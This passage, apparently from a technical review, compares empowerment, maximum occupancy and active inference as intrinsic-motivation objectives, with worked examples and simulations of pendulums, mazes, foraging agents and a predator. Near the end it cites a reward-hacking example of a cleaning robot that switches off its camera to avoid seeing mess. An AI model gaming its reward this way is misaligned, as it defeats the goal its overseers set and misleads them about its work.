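This preference depends on the sensor's errors. If the sensor were perfect and the only noise came from random kicks to the pole, with a variance of 1 at each step, the upright pole would magnify the kicks as much as the pushes. Both positions would then have an empowerment of 0.5 bits, and the agent would have no reason to raise the pole. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore treat sensor noise as essential when comparing states.

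One test used a simulated pendulum that began hanging down. The motor's torque was limited to 1 newton metre, and the agent looked only half a second ahead. With empowerment as its objective, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds until it reached the top, then held it there with very small torques. The kicked version and the controlled Lyapunov exponent took about 10 seconds.

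The agent also raised a double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from another, using a motor only at the joint between them. In a third simulation, it balanced a pole on a cart by pushing the cart. The agent received no reward for reaching the upright position. However, it started with the equations of motion, which an animal or robot in a new setting would have to learn.

These results are better evidence for empowerment as a control rule than the maze maps are, because the agent had to act on what it calculated. They do not show that empowerment would suit a task such as keeping the pole hanging still, where small pushes have little effect.

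### Control by the agent and influence on it

The usual definition of empowerment assumes that an agent commits to its actions in advance. When an agent instead reacts to what it observes, information flows both ways between agent and world, and mutual information alone cannot separate the two directions. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, measures only how much earlier signals from one side reduce uncertainty about later signals from the other.

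In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) extend directed information to any chosen stretches of time. They use this extended measure to define plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent that follows a fixed plan whatever it observes has no plasticity.

The definitions treat the agent and the environment alike, as functions that each take the history of signals so far and give probabilities for their own next signal. It follows almost directly that swapping the labels turns the agent's empowerment into the environment's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity into the environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her influence on him is also his responsiveness to her.

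Abel and colleagues' more substantial result is a limit on the total information that can flow between agent and environment. They prove that, for given sequences of actions and observations, the information flowing from agent to environment plus the information flowing back equals the mutual information between the two sequences, given what came before. That total cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence.

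Suppose an agent and a lamp take turns sending each other ten binary signals each, and the agent goes first. The information flowing from agent to lamp (control) and from lamp to agent (plasticity) can then total at most 10 bits. If the agent tosses a coin for each action and the lamp always obeys, the agent exercises 10 bits of control and has no plasticity. If the lamp flickers at random and the agent copies each flicker in its next action, the agent exercises no control and has 9 bits of plasticity, since its first action comes before any observation.

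So no agent can maximise both over the same stretches, although it can alternate between them. This limit applies to the control that a particular agent exercises, not to empowerment in the original sense, which depends on what the agent could have done. Someone who responds to every flicker of a lamp may also have a switch that would override it, and leaving the switch alone does not reduce their potential control.

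Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the lamp. The lever becomes more reliable with each room to the right, until in the rightmost room the mouse fully controls the lamp. The mouse gets the most new information in the leftmost room, but it has plasticity there only if that information changes its actions.

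Abel and colleagues also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. But by their definition, every agent has zero plasticity in a fully deterministic environment. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, a walker's past actions determine everything it sees, so even a walker that turned whenever it saw a wall would have no plasticity and would not count as an agent. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that zero plasticity in such environments may seem puzzling. They suggest measuring how observations affect an agent's beliefs or memory instead, because a deterministic world can still look random to an agent that has forgotten part of its past.

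## The maximum occupancy principle

Empowerment measures the control an agent could exercise, so an agent can have high empowerment and still do the same thing every day. The maximum occupancy principle instead rewards the variety an agent actually produces. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2024) propose that the goal of behaviour is to occupy as much as possible of the space of future paths, where a path is a sequence of actions and the states that follow them.

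### The objective

At each step the agent earns an intrinsic reward, which is larger when it takes an action that its policy makes improbable and when an improbable state follows. On average, its reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t=\alpha H(A|s_t)+\beta H(S'|s_t,a_t)$$

The value of starting in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is the expected total of these rewards, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$:

$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\big]$$

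The action weight $\alpha$ is positive and applies to the randomness of the agent's own choices. The state weight $\beta$ is zero or more and applies to the unpredictability of the world once the agent has acted. This unpredictability lowers the agent's score under empowerment.

Death is an absorbing state in which the only action is to stay. It has no entropy of either kind, so its value is zero, and no other state can have a negative value. The agent therefore usually has a reason to stay alive without a separate penalty for dying, as with empowerment.

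"Occupancy" refers to paths rather than places. The agent keeps no record of where it has been and gets no extra reward for reaching somewhere new. If it tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stay on its square or move to the next one, it receives 1 bit of action entropy per step indefinitely. It would receive the same amount by tossing a coin at each fork of an endlessly branching road.

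### Deriving entropy from conditions on occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that entropy is the only reasonable measure of occupancy. They suppose that a step with probability $p$ brings an occupancy gain $C(p)$, and impose four conditions:

- The gain depends only on the step's probability.
- Less probable steps bring larger gains.
- The gain changes smoothly with probability.
- The expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from its first step plus the expected gain from its second.

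The last condition largely determines the formula for the gain. Two certain steps in a row must bring the same gain as one, so $C(1)=2C(1)$ and the gain is zero. More generally, gains must add where probabilities multiply, so the gain must be a logarithm, $C(p)=-k\ln p$ with $k$ positive, as in Ortega and Braun's derivation. The average gain is entropy. A gain of $1-p$ would also favour rare steps, but it violates the condition because two coin tosses would bring 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if counted separately and 0.75 if counted as one path with a probability of 1/4.

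The proof shows how to measure occupancy for someone who already wants to maximise it. Its second condition, that rare steps count for more, states a preference for variety that the proof does not justify.

The proof also covers less than the full objective. The probability of a step is the probability of the action multiplied by the probability of the state that follows, so the logarithm gives both entropies the same weight. In their supplement, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then generalise to separate weights. Their experiments use $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ by default, which gives the state entropy no weight. This matters in a world with a randomly moving predator, but not when every action has only one possible result, because the state entropy is then zero.

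### The best policy

The best policy has the familiar softmax form, with future entropy in place of utility:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta H(S'|s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V^*(s')}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad V^*(s)=\alpha\ln Z(s)$$

The value of each state depends on the values of the states that might follow it. To find these values, a program can set them all to zero, then apply the formula to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure always converges to the same answer. Only the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ affects the policy.

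Suppose an agent has nine actions at every step. One kills it, and the other eight return it to the same situation. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no state entropy, staying alive is worth about 20.8 nats. The agent therefore takes the fatal action about once in a billion steps and chooses evenly among the other eight. A policy that maximises randomness can thus avoid a fatal action almost every time.

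If the agent minimised relative entropy from a default policy that was uniform over the available actions, instead of maximising entropy, it would have no preference between life and death. Its relative entropy would be zero whether it was dead, with only one action available, or alive and choosing uniformly at random. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested such an agent in a simulated world where it needed food, and it soon died.

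### The three rooms

Over a single step, the principle gives these values in bits:

| Room | Action entropy | State entropy | $\alpha=1,\ \beta=1$ | $\alpha=1,\ \beta=0$ | $\alpha=1,\ \beta=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the agent prefers room B, as it would if it maximised causal path entropy. With the state weight at zero, it has no preference between A and B. The utility of 10 in room C has no effect in either case.

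The agent sometimes enters a room other than the one it values most. If it applies the softmax rule to the choice of room, without discounting the one step inside, and the weights are equal, it enters B 86% of the time, A 11% and C 3%. With the state weight at zero, it takes each of the nine combinations of room and action equally often, so it enters C one time in nine.

The last column shows a variant that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention as an approximation to empowerment. It correctly favours room A, but it gives room B a negative value, whereas room B's empowerment is zero. An agent with these weights would therefore prefer death, which has value zero, to a room it could not control. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues do not use negative weights in their experiments.

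### When variety is worth dying for

The agent's wish to survive is a wish for future entropy, so enough entropy now can outweigh it. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 compares a short, varied life with a long, restricted one. The world is predictable, so only its own choices count:

| Life | Calculation | Value in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nine actions for ten steps, then death | $\ln 9\times(1-0.9^{10})/0.1$ | 14.3 |
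| Four actions for ever | $\ln 4/0.1$ | 13.9 |
| Five actions for ever | $\ln 5/0.1$ | 16.1 |

The agent accepts death to have nine actions instead of four, but not to have nine instead of five. It follows these preferences only probabilistically. If the two lives lay behind two doors, the agent would use the softmax rule and choose the fatal door 60% of the time in the first comparison and still 17% of the time in the second.

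The result depends heavily on the discount factor, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues interpret as the probability that a path continues for another step. At 0.9, the agent treats every step as having a one in ten chance of being the last, so losing everything after the tenth step reduces the value of its life comparatively little. Above about 0.905, it prefers having four actions for ever. At 0.99, the long life is worth 139 nats and the short one 21. The experiments used discount factors of 0.98 or more in their standard settings, and agents that look so far ahead rarely give up a longer life for more variety.

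If an agent has only one action available at each step in a predictable world, the principle assigns its life zero value, the same as death. This is true for any discount factor, however long and pleasant the life is.

### Looking for food in four rooms

The main experiment compared three simulated agents on a grid of four connected rooms, each five squares by five, with food in one corner of each room. An agent could move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally, or stay where it was, but it could not choose to walk into a wall. Each step used one unit of energy. An agent could store up to 100 units and died when it ran out.

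The occupancy agent maximised the entropy of its actions, with a discount factor of 0.99. The random walker chose each available move with equal probability. The third agent sought a reward that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe in the main text as food. Their supplement, however, specifies a reward of 1 for each step alive and an extra 0.00001 for reaching food, to break ties, so in effect this agent maximised survival. It also took random actions 45% of the time, a rate that let it live about as long as the occupancy agent.

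In episodes of 50,000 steps, with food worth 10 units, the occupancy agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms. It visited every square in the arena except when food provided very little energy. The reward seeker spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died before it got far. When the occupancy agent was down to five units of energy, it moved with little or no randomness toward food.

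This supports the claim that an agent can feed itself without a reward for eating. It is weaker evidence that reward seekers can't roam, because the reward seeker had nothing to gain from visiting another room. The reward seeker was also equally random everywhere, so it had to stay close to food to survive its mistakes. The occupancy agent could be random when it was safe and precise when it was hungry, but an agent with both a reward and an entropy bonus can do this too.

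With the state weight at zero, the occupancy objective is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with every reward set to zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used this connection to compare two agents. They gave an entropy-regularised agent a reward for food and varied its temperature. It ate often at low temperatures and seldom at high ones. They then varied how much energy an occupancy agent without rewards could store, and found a very similar curve, with the agent eating often when its store was small and seldom when it was large. A small energy store can therefore produce much the same eating behaviour as a reward for food, provided that running out of energy is fatal.

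An agent that maximised five-step empowerment in the same rooms kept moving between the middle of a room and the food. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count this lack of variety as a drawback, though variety is what their own agent maximises. Someone who wanted a machine to stay ready for instructions might prefer the empowerment-maximising agent.

### The noisy room

A machine that seeks unpredictable sights may never leave a television showing random static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and it is a risk for any agent that values randomness in the world. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues created a version of this problem by making one of the four rooms noisy. An agent in that room moved to a random neighbouring square or stayed put, with equal probabilities, regardless of the action it chose. Food anywhere now filled the agent's whole energy store.

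In the noisy room, a move from a square away from the walls has nine equally likely results, which gives 2.20 nats of state entropy. With a state weight of 0.3, this adds 0.66 nats per step to the 2.20 nats the agent can earn from its own choices. Outside the noisy room, each move has only one possible result, so state entropy adds nothing.

Agents with larger state weights spent more time in the noisy room. But agents with higher discount factors spent less time there, because random movement does not reliably lead to food. Looking ahead therefore protects an agent when the noise is dangerous. It would not help if the noisy room also kept the agent fed, since the agent would then get more entropy at every step there without shortening its life.

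Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard this as a way to model attitudes to risk, and cite evidence that people also prefer noisy televisions under some conditions. But a modeller can get either attraction or avoidance by adjusting the state weight and the discount factor, so observing either in an animal would not test the principle. A fair test would estimate both parameters from one task and use them to predict behaviour in another.

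### Poles and a four-legged robot

The agent that swung its pole from side to side instead of balancing it had five possible actions: a large or small push in either direction, or no push. The reward seeker that kept its pole nearly upright made no random moves in the main comparison. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested a reward seeker that made enough random moves for its lifetime to match the occupancy agent's, but its behaviour still varied little.

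They then made each push on the right half of the track fail with a fixed probability. With the state weight at zero, the agent spent less time on the right as failures became more common. With a larger state weight it spent more time there, which could substantially shorten its life. At a state weight of 1, it spent the most time there when the failure rate was intermediate. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a form of stochastic resonance, but entropy alone makes some such peak likely, because a push that always fails is as predictable as one that always works.

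The method also worked on a simulated four-legged robot, which has too many states to calculate exact values. A learning program trained the robot with zero reward, and the robot learned to stay on its feet and walk, sometimes jumping or spinning. A robot rewarded for survival stayed still for long periods. When the robots had to find food for energy, the occupancy robot went straight to it, then wandered off in varied directions. It typically reached the food sooner than the reward-seeking robots, even though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues left out one of the five reward seekers because it often failed to arrive.

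### A predator and a pet

Another experiment put a simulated mouse in an arena with one food source, a cat and a small home that the cat could not enter. An obstacle stood in the middle, with gaps above and below it. The cat moved partly at random but tended to move towards the mouse. The mouse knew where the cat was and maximised the entropy of its own actions, with a discount factor of 0.98.

The occupancy-maximising mouse often approached the cat, led it around the obstacle, and then reached the unguarded food. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for each step it survived also led the cat around the obstacle, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The occupancy-maximising mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked capture to eat when it was close to starving.

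Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues matched the two mice for average lifetime, so the experiment could not show that variety helped the mouse survive. Variety might help against a predator that learned its prey's habits, but this cat followed a fixed rule. The state weight was also zero. With a higher weight, the mouse would have been rewarded for the cat's unpredictable movements as well as its own.

In the pet experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used the state weight to model what they call a basic form of altruism. An agent and its pet shared a five-by-five grid with a fence down the middle, which the agent could open or close using a lever in one corner. The agent could walk through the fence even when it was closed. The pet moved at random and could cross only when the fence was open. The agent's state included the pet's position, and neither of them could die.

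With the state weight at zero, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because using the lever was just another available action. This rose to nearly all the time as the weight increased to 1. A closed fence limits the pet to at most six squares at each step, compared with nine in the open, so opening it can add up to 0.41 nats of state entropy.

The word "altruism" overstates this behaviour. The agent would also open a valve to release a cloud of gas, and it would value an agitated pet more than a calm one. If the pet wanted to sleep undisturbed in a corner, the agent would gain nothing by letting it.

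### Kiefer's objection about death

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Alex Kiefer argues that the agents avoid death only because of how the model represents it. Real death breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings and so raises physical entropy, which means an agent that only maximised entropy should be drawn to it. The simulated agents avoid death because the modeller has already separated their actions from the states of the world and defined death as a state with no choice of action. Kiefer concludes that the principle needs the extra constraint that the agent continue to exist as something distinct from its environment.

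The objection depends on the state weight. If it is zero, the agent receives no reward for the decay of its body, and death still has no value because a dead agent takes no actions. If both weights are 1, death can be worth more than life. For example, an agent with four actions in a predictable world receives 2 bits per step while it lives. If its remains changed unpredictably at 3 bits per step, death would be worth more than life at every discount factor.

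However, high physical entropy does not guarantee such a rate. A heap of dust has high physical entropy because a vast number of microscopic arrangements look the same, but its appearance tomorrow is easy to predict. The occupancy objective rewards unpredictable changes of state, so death is attractive only if the model describes the remains in enough detail for their changes to be hard to predict. Kiefer is right that the survival instinct depends on a modelling choice, but higher physical entropy alone is not enough to reverse that instinct.

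A related problem arises even with the state weight at zero, the default in the experiments. The program ended the robot's run when its torso touched the ground, and the cart's when its pole leaned too far. But a robot on its back can still move its legs, and a cart with a fallen pole can still roll. If the simulations had let them continue with the same set of actions, staying upright would have had no advantage, and purely random movement would have been the best policy.

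Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that absorbing states are critical to the interesting behaviour. They argue that these states differ from rewards because a reward specifies what an agent should accomplish, while an absorbing state specifies only what it should not do. This distinction is fair, since avoiding a fall leaves open where and how the robot walks. But somebody still has to decide what counts as death, and these robots stood up because of that decision. In animals, natural selection and physics determine much of what counts as death, so the principle is more plausible as an account of animal behaviour than as a way to build robots without specifying any goal.

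Kiefer also questions how much the comparisons with rival theories show, because the agents could observe everything about their surroundings and so had nothing to gain from seeking information. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote addressed this point in their 2026 comparison by limiting what the agents could observe.

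## Active inference and constrained entropy

In active inference, an agent acts both to see what it prefers to see and to find out what it doesn't know. The theory developed from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which is roughly that organisms act to keep a good fit between the world and their internal model of it. The agent favours actions with low expected free energy, a quantity that contains both an entropy and something very like a utility.

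### Expected free energy

The agent cannot see the state of the world $s$ directly, only an observation $o$ that depends on it. For each action $a$, it predicts the states and observations that would follow, $Q(s|a)$ and $Q(o|a)$. It also has a preference distribution $\tilde P(o)$, which gives high probabilities to observations it would like to make. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common form of expected free energy:

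$$G(a)=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\big[\ln\tilde P(o)\big]}_{\text{preferred observations}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|a)}\big[D\big(Q(s|o,a)\,\|\,Q(s|a)\big)\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

Here $D$ is relative entropy. Information gain is how far the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs about the state. The other standard form is

$$G(a)=\underbrace{D\big(Q(o|a)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|a)}\big[H(P(o|s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

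Risk measures how far the predicted observations diverge from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the state. The two forms are equal because information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity.

A common test is a T-shaped maze, which *Active Inference* (2026) uses. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with equal chances of either arrangement, and a cue shows which arm has the cheese. Suppose the agent looks one step ahead and has log preferences of 1 for cheese, −3 for a shock and 0 for anything else, before scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose it can also stay where it is, or visit a broken cue that points left or right at random. In nats, its options are:

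| Option | Preference cost | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Working cue | 1.75 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Broken cue | 1.75 | 0 | 1.06 | 0.69 | 1.75 |
| Either arm | 2.75 | 0.69 | 2.06 | 0 | 2.06 |

The preference term is the average of $-\ln\tilde P(o)$. The agent visits the working cue, which scores 0.69 nats (one bit) better than staying. The broken cue is no better than staying, because its ambiguity cancels the gain from its varied observations. In the simulations of *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), an agent without the information term found the starting point and the cue equally attractive.

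*Active Inference* attributes the cue's appeal to the bit of information it provides. But an arm provides the same bit, since finding cheese or a shock also reveals where the cheese is. The cue beats the arms here only because the agent dislikes the shock more than it likes the cheese. If the shock had a log preference of −1, the cue and the arms would tie.

Avoiding ambiguity can also lead an agent to look in the wrong place. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because they would be visible there.

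Some versions of the theory measure risk over states instead of observations, which can give a different answer. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) tried to derive four common versions from a single definition. One definition has a known justification but yields only two of the four. Another yields all four, but nobody has justified it, and it limits what the agent can prefer to observe. If a thermometer gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, the agent cannot have a preferred probability of "warm" above 0.9, because no state of the world would produce that.

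### Preferences as utilities

The logarithm of the preference distribution acts as a utility function. If the distribution's probabilities are proportional to $e^{U(o)/T}$, as in Wentworth's account of description length, minimising the preference cost maximises expected utility. Da Costa and colleagues accept this equivalence. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) adds that an agent without preferences would maximise only information gain.

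When both terms are present, the scale of the utilities matters, because one nat of information is worth $T$ units of utility. If the agent can see every state, there is no ambiguity, and the information gain from an action is the entropy of its result. At $T=1$, a coin toss between two outcomes worth 0.5 each then scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the agent would choose it over a certain outcome worth 1. No expected utility maximiser with these utilities would make that choice, because both results of the toss are worse than the certain outcome.

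In the three-room example, an active inference agent with $T=1$ goes to room C for its utility of 10. If its preferences are flat, it goes to room B, where the result of each action has 3 bits of entropy, while results in A and C have none. If C has a utility of 10 and B has a utility of 0, the agent prefers B for a single action once $T$ exceeds about 4.8. The threshold is the same for an agent rewarded for the entropy of the end state.

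An agent can value information without an information term in its objective. Wei compares two planners that maximise only expected reward. One takes into account that it will update its beliefs, while the other plans as if it never could. The difference between their expected rewards is the value of information. In one maze, one arm gives a reward of 1, the other gives −1, and a cue shows which is which. The first planner expects to use the cue and is sure of getting 1 after two moves. The second expects 0 from either arm, so the information is worth 1.

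Wei shows that the standard active inference agent also plans as if it would not learn, but adds a bonus for information gain, which helps close the gap. On this account, the bonus is a substitute for working out how the information would help. It can also distract the agent from its task. For example, a sign showing where last week's cheese was could earn the same bonus as the cue, though it would never help the agent find food.

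*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) reports a related limit on the standard active inference scheme, which maximises reward only one step ahead even as the temperature approaches zero. A recursive version, which accounts for its future beliefs when planning, can maximise reward over any finite horizon.

### Does active inference subsume expected utility?

Da Costa and colleagues claim that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) challenges this with three examples.

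Supporters of active inference had reported that an expected utility agent does badly in a maze whose arms it cannot leave, because it is indifferent between visiting the cue and staying put. Kuhn answers that such an agent should compare whole plans. Picking an arm at random has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while visiting the cue and then the cheese has a utility of 1, so the agent visits the cue.

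In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm and correct its mistake. Over two moves, guessing brings a total reward of 2 or 0, and visiting the cue first brings 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent between these plans. If its utility is the square root of the total reward, guessing has an expected utility of about 0.71 and visiting the cue has 1, so the agent prefers the cue. Economists have long used utility functions like this to represent risk aversion, so caution is no reason to abandon expected utility.

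Kuhn's third example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The path up the first succeeds with probability 0.6 and reaches 1 kilometre. The path up the second succeeds with probability 0.4 and reaches 1.5 kilometres. Failure leaves the paraglider in a chasm, at a height of zero. Both choices have an average height of 0.6 kilometres and the same entropy, so an active inference agent whose log preferences equal height is indifferent. A risk-averse expected utility agent chooses the safer mountain.

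The paraglider example depends on the preferences given to the active inference agent. If its log preferences equalled the square root of height, it would also choose the safer mountain. Kuhn recognises this but doubts that active inference can allow each agent its own utility function, since the theory is supposed to derive behaviour from physics. If it can, the active inference agent matches the risk-averse one by using the same utility function.

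Kuhn then adds information costs to the expected utility agent, following Ortega and Braun. The agent can shift its distribution towards better results, but only by a limited relative entropy. Kuhn treats the best distribution, which has the familiar exponential form, as the agent's preferences, and assumes it is the same for every action. When the agent can see every state, the resulting objective is identical to that of active inference.

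That match depends heavily on the assumption. Without it, the agent with information costs ranks actions by their soft value, which at a temperature of 1 is $\ln\sum_s P(s|a)e^{U(s)}$. If utility equals height, the soft value is 0.71 for the safer mountain and 0.87 for the taller one, so this agent would climb the taller mountain, while the active inference agent is indifferent.

When states are hidden, the two objectives differ even under the assumption. Kuhn's agent minimises expected free energy minus ambiguity, which leaves only risk. Both cues in the maze have a risk of 1.06, so whether a cue works would not affect this agent's choice.

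### Kiefer's unifying argument

In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer argues that empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy share a common principle. The argument runs as follows:

1. Jaynes's principle maximises entropy subject to constraints. Physicists can express those constraints as an energy, so maximising entropy under them means minimising a free energy, which is energy minus entropy.
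2. Empowerment maximises the variety of an agent's observations while minimising the variety that remains once its actions are known. The constraint is that the variety must be controllable.
3. Expected free energy is also an energy minus an entropy. An agent that minimises it maximises the entropy of its future states, subject to a constraint from its model, which includes its preferences. A fuller version of the theory maximises the entropy of the agent's policy as well.
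4. Maximum occupancy has no explicit constraint, but its agents behave intelligently only because the model keeps them distinct from their surroundings, as Kiefer's objection about death was meant to show.
5. All three therefore maximise entropy, and they differ in their constraints.

Active inference and maximum occupancy are closely linked. If an active inference agent can see everything, has flat preferences and also maximises the entropy of its policy, it behaves in the three rooms exactly as the occupancy agent does with equal weights on actions and states.

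The link with empowerment is weaker. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), information gain is the mutual information between future states and observations, whereas empowerment concerns actions and observations. A person watching a live broadcast may learn a lot about the world without being able to change it. Kiefer cites a claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky. That condition does not hold in the three-room example, where room B carries the least risk under flat preferences but an agent seeking empowerment goes to room A.

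Kiefer's derivation of the link also contains a slip. It equates the mutual information between policy and final observation with the entropy of the policy minus the entropy of the observation given the policy, but the first term should be the entropy of the observation. In room B, Kiefer's formula gives 2 − 3 = −1 bit, while the mutual information is 3 − 3 = 0. The formula describes the maximum occupancy variant with a negative state weight, and it would reward an agent for having two buttons that do the same thing.

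### Constraints and utilities

A constraint can have the same effect as a utility function. An agent that maximises the entropy of its choice, subject to its average utility reaching some level, follows a softmax rule, just as it would if it maximised average utility plus entropy weighted by some temperature.

Calling the utility a constraint makes entropy sound like the agent's real aim, but it doesn't change the behaviour. The claim that an agent maximises entropy under some constraint also excludes very little. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability $p_i$ has the highest entropy among all policies with the same average of $\ln p_i$. Someone who carries an umbrella 99% of the time and someone who carries one 1% of the time are therefore both maximising entropy under a constraint, and we need to know the constraint to predict what either will do.

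Active inference constrains entropy with a preference distribution, which does most of what utility did. Kiefer says that this distribution can function like explicit rewards, and that the more an agent commits to a goal, the less it keeps its options open. He prefers to interpret the distribution as describing the states a creature must stay within to persist. That would give preferences a source in biology, but what usually happens to a creature can differ from what it wants. Someone with chronic pain, for example, has good reason to expect pain tomorrow but doesn't want it. Champion and colleagues find a similar confusion in the theory's notation, which often uses one symbol for both the observations an agent prefers and those its model predicts, even though the predictions should change as the agent learns and its preferences usually stay fixed.

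Empowerment fits Kiefer's argument better. Its constraint, that the agent can control the result, doesn't rank one result above another. In maximum occupancy, the modeller's definition of death rules out some outcomes without ranking the rest, so it isn't a complete utility function either.

In a later essay about artificial intelligence, *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) makes the broader claim that agency itself is constrained entropy maximisation. His example is a fire. Someone arranges the kindling and logs, which constrain the flow of energy, but the fire burns and spreads by itself. Similarly, he thinks an organism's knowledge consists of constraints, while its motivation comes from the tendency of physical systems towards entropy.

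Kiefer uses this idea to explain why a program might cheat, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its camera. Such a program has no motive to question its reward function, whereas people can change their habits and even their fears. He attributes this flexibility to physical randomness in living bodies. Digital computers suppress such randomness, and he concludes that only systems whose physical fluctuations drive their thinking could have values of their own.

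Randomness may help a creature find new goals, but it doesn't explain why the creature keeps some and rejects others. Kiefer considers the case of a person who takes up meditation to become calmer, and such a person already has a reason to change. He also accepts that specific values act as constraints, and that on his account plankton are "deeply aligned" with humans. Agreeing on a particular goal takes more than this kind of alignment, so even in his theory entropy doesn't determine what an agent should pursue.

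### Two uncertain food sources

In their 2026 comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put all three kinds of agent on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners. At each step, a full source stayed full with probability 0.8 and an empty one refilled with probability 0.2. An agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal supplied 15, and an agent could store at most 30.

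The occupancy agent, which maximised only the entropy of its own actions, travelled between both sources. Its choices were varied when it had more than about 15 units of energy and became more direct as its energy ran low. The active inference agent, which followed its best policy without randomness, settled at one source and stayed near it. The empowerment agent also found one source and explored only nearby, but it looked only five steps ahead and the sources were eight moves apart, so it could not have taken the other one into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote left out a ten-step version because it would have taken too much computation.

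They then varied the temperature of the active inference agent. At a temperature of 2 it survived for an average of 539 steps and typically visited nearly the whole grid. At 0.1 it survived for 4,883 steps, but spent 99.8% of its time on a single food source. To compare the two theories more evenly, they chose a temperature of 1.25, which gave the active inference agent a lifespan and a variety of actions similar to the occupancy agent's:

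| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time standing on food | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

So random action alone did not produce wide exploration. At a low temperature, the active inference agent could survive far longer than the occupancy agent, but it explored little of the grid.

The active inference agent's preferences gave running out of energy a probability of one in a million. The result also depended on a separate number, the total expected free energy that the agent assigned to being dead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the stated preference implies a value of about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, which implies a preference for death of 0.37, where 1 would make it as acceptable as any other state. They tried three values:

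- At 0, agents with temperatures of about 0.4 or more ranked being nearly dead above being well fed.
- At 100, agents avoided death but still explored when they had plenty of energy.
- At 1,382, agents lived much longer, but became almost completely predictable when low on energy and used a smaller part of the grid.

The matched comparison therefore uses an active inference agent that is much less averse to death than its stated preferences imply. The value made little difference at low temperatures, so the finding that a nearly deterministic agent stays by one source is more secure.

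The layout of the grid also favoured staying put. The agent could get reliable observations only at the food sources, so seeking food and avoiding ambiguity both led it to the same corners. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely where there are many things to learn. A lookout point away from the food, from which an agent could see both sources, would help to separate the two motives.

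## Whether entropy can be written as a utility

If a utility function is only a convenient way to represent preferences, as formalists hold, an agent that seeks entropy might have one, depending on which entropy it seeks. Empowerment can serve as an ordinary utility over states, but the entropy of an agent's own choices cannot.

### The conflict with independence

Suppose an agent wants only to maximise the entropy of what it will receive. Getting an apple for sure and getting a banana for sure both have zero entropy, so the agent is indifferent between them. A fair coin toss between the two has 1 bit of entropy, so the agent strictly prefers the toss to either fruit.

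An agent that values the entropy of its outcomes violates the independence axiom. A mixed coin gives an apple on heads and a banana on tails, while a banana coin gives a banana either way. The coins differ only on heads, and the agent doesn't care whether it gets an apple or a banana. By the axiom, it should be indifferent between the coins, but it prefers the mixed coin because its outcome has 1 bit more entropy.

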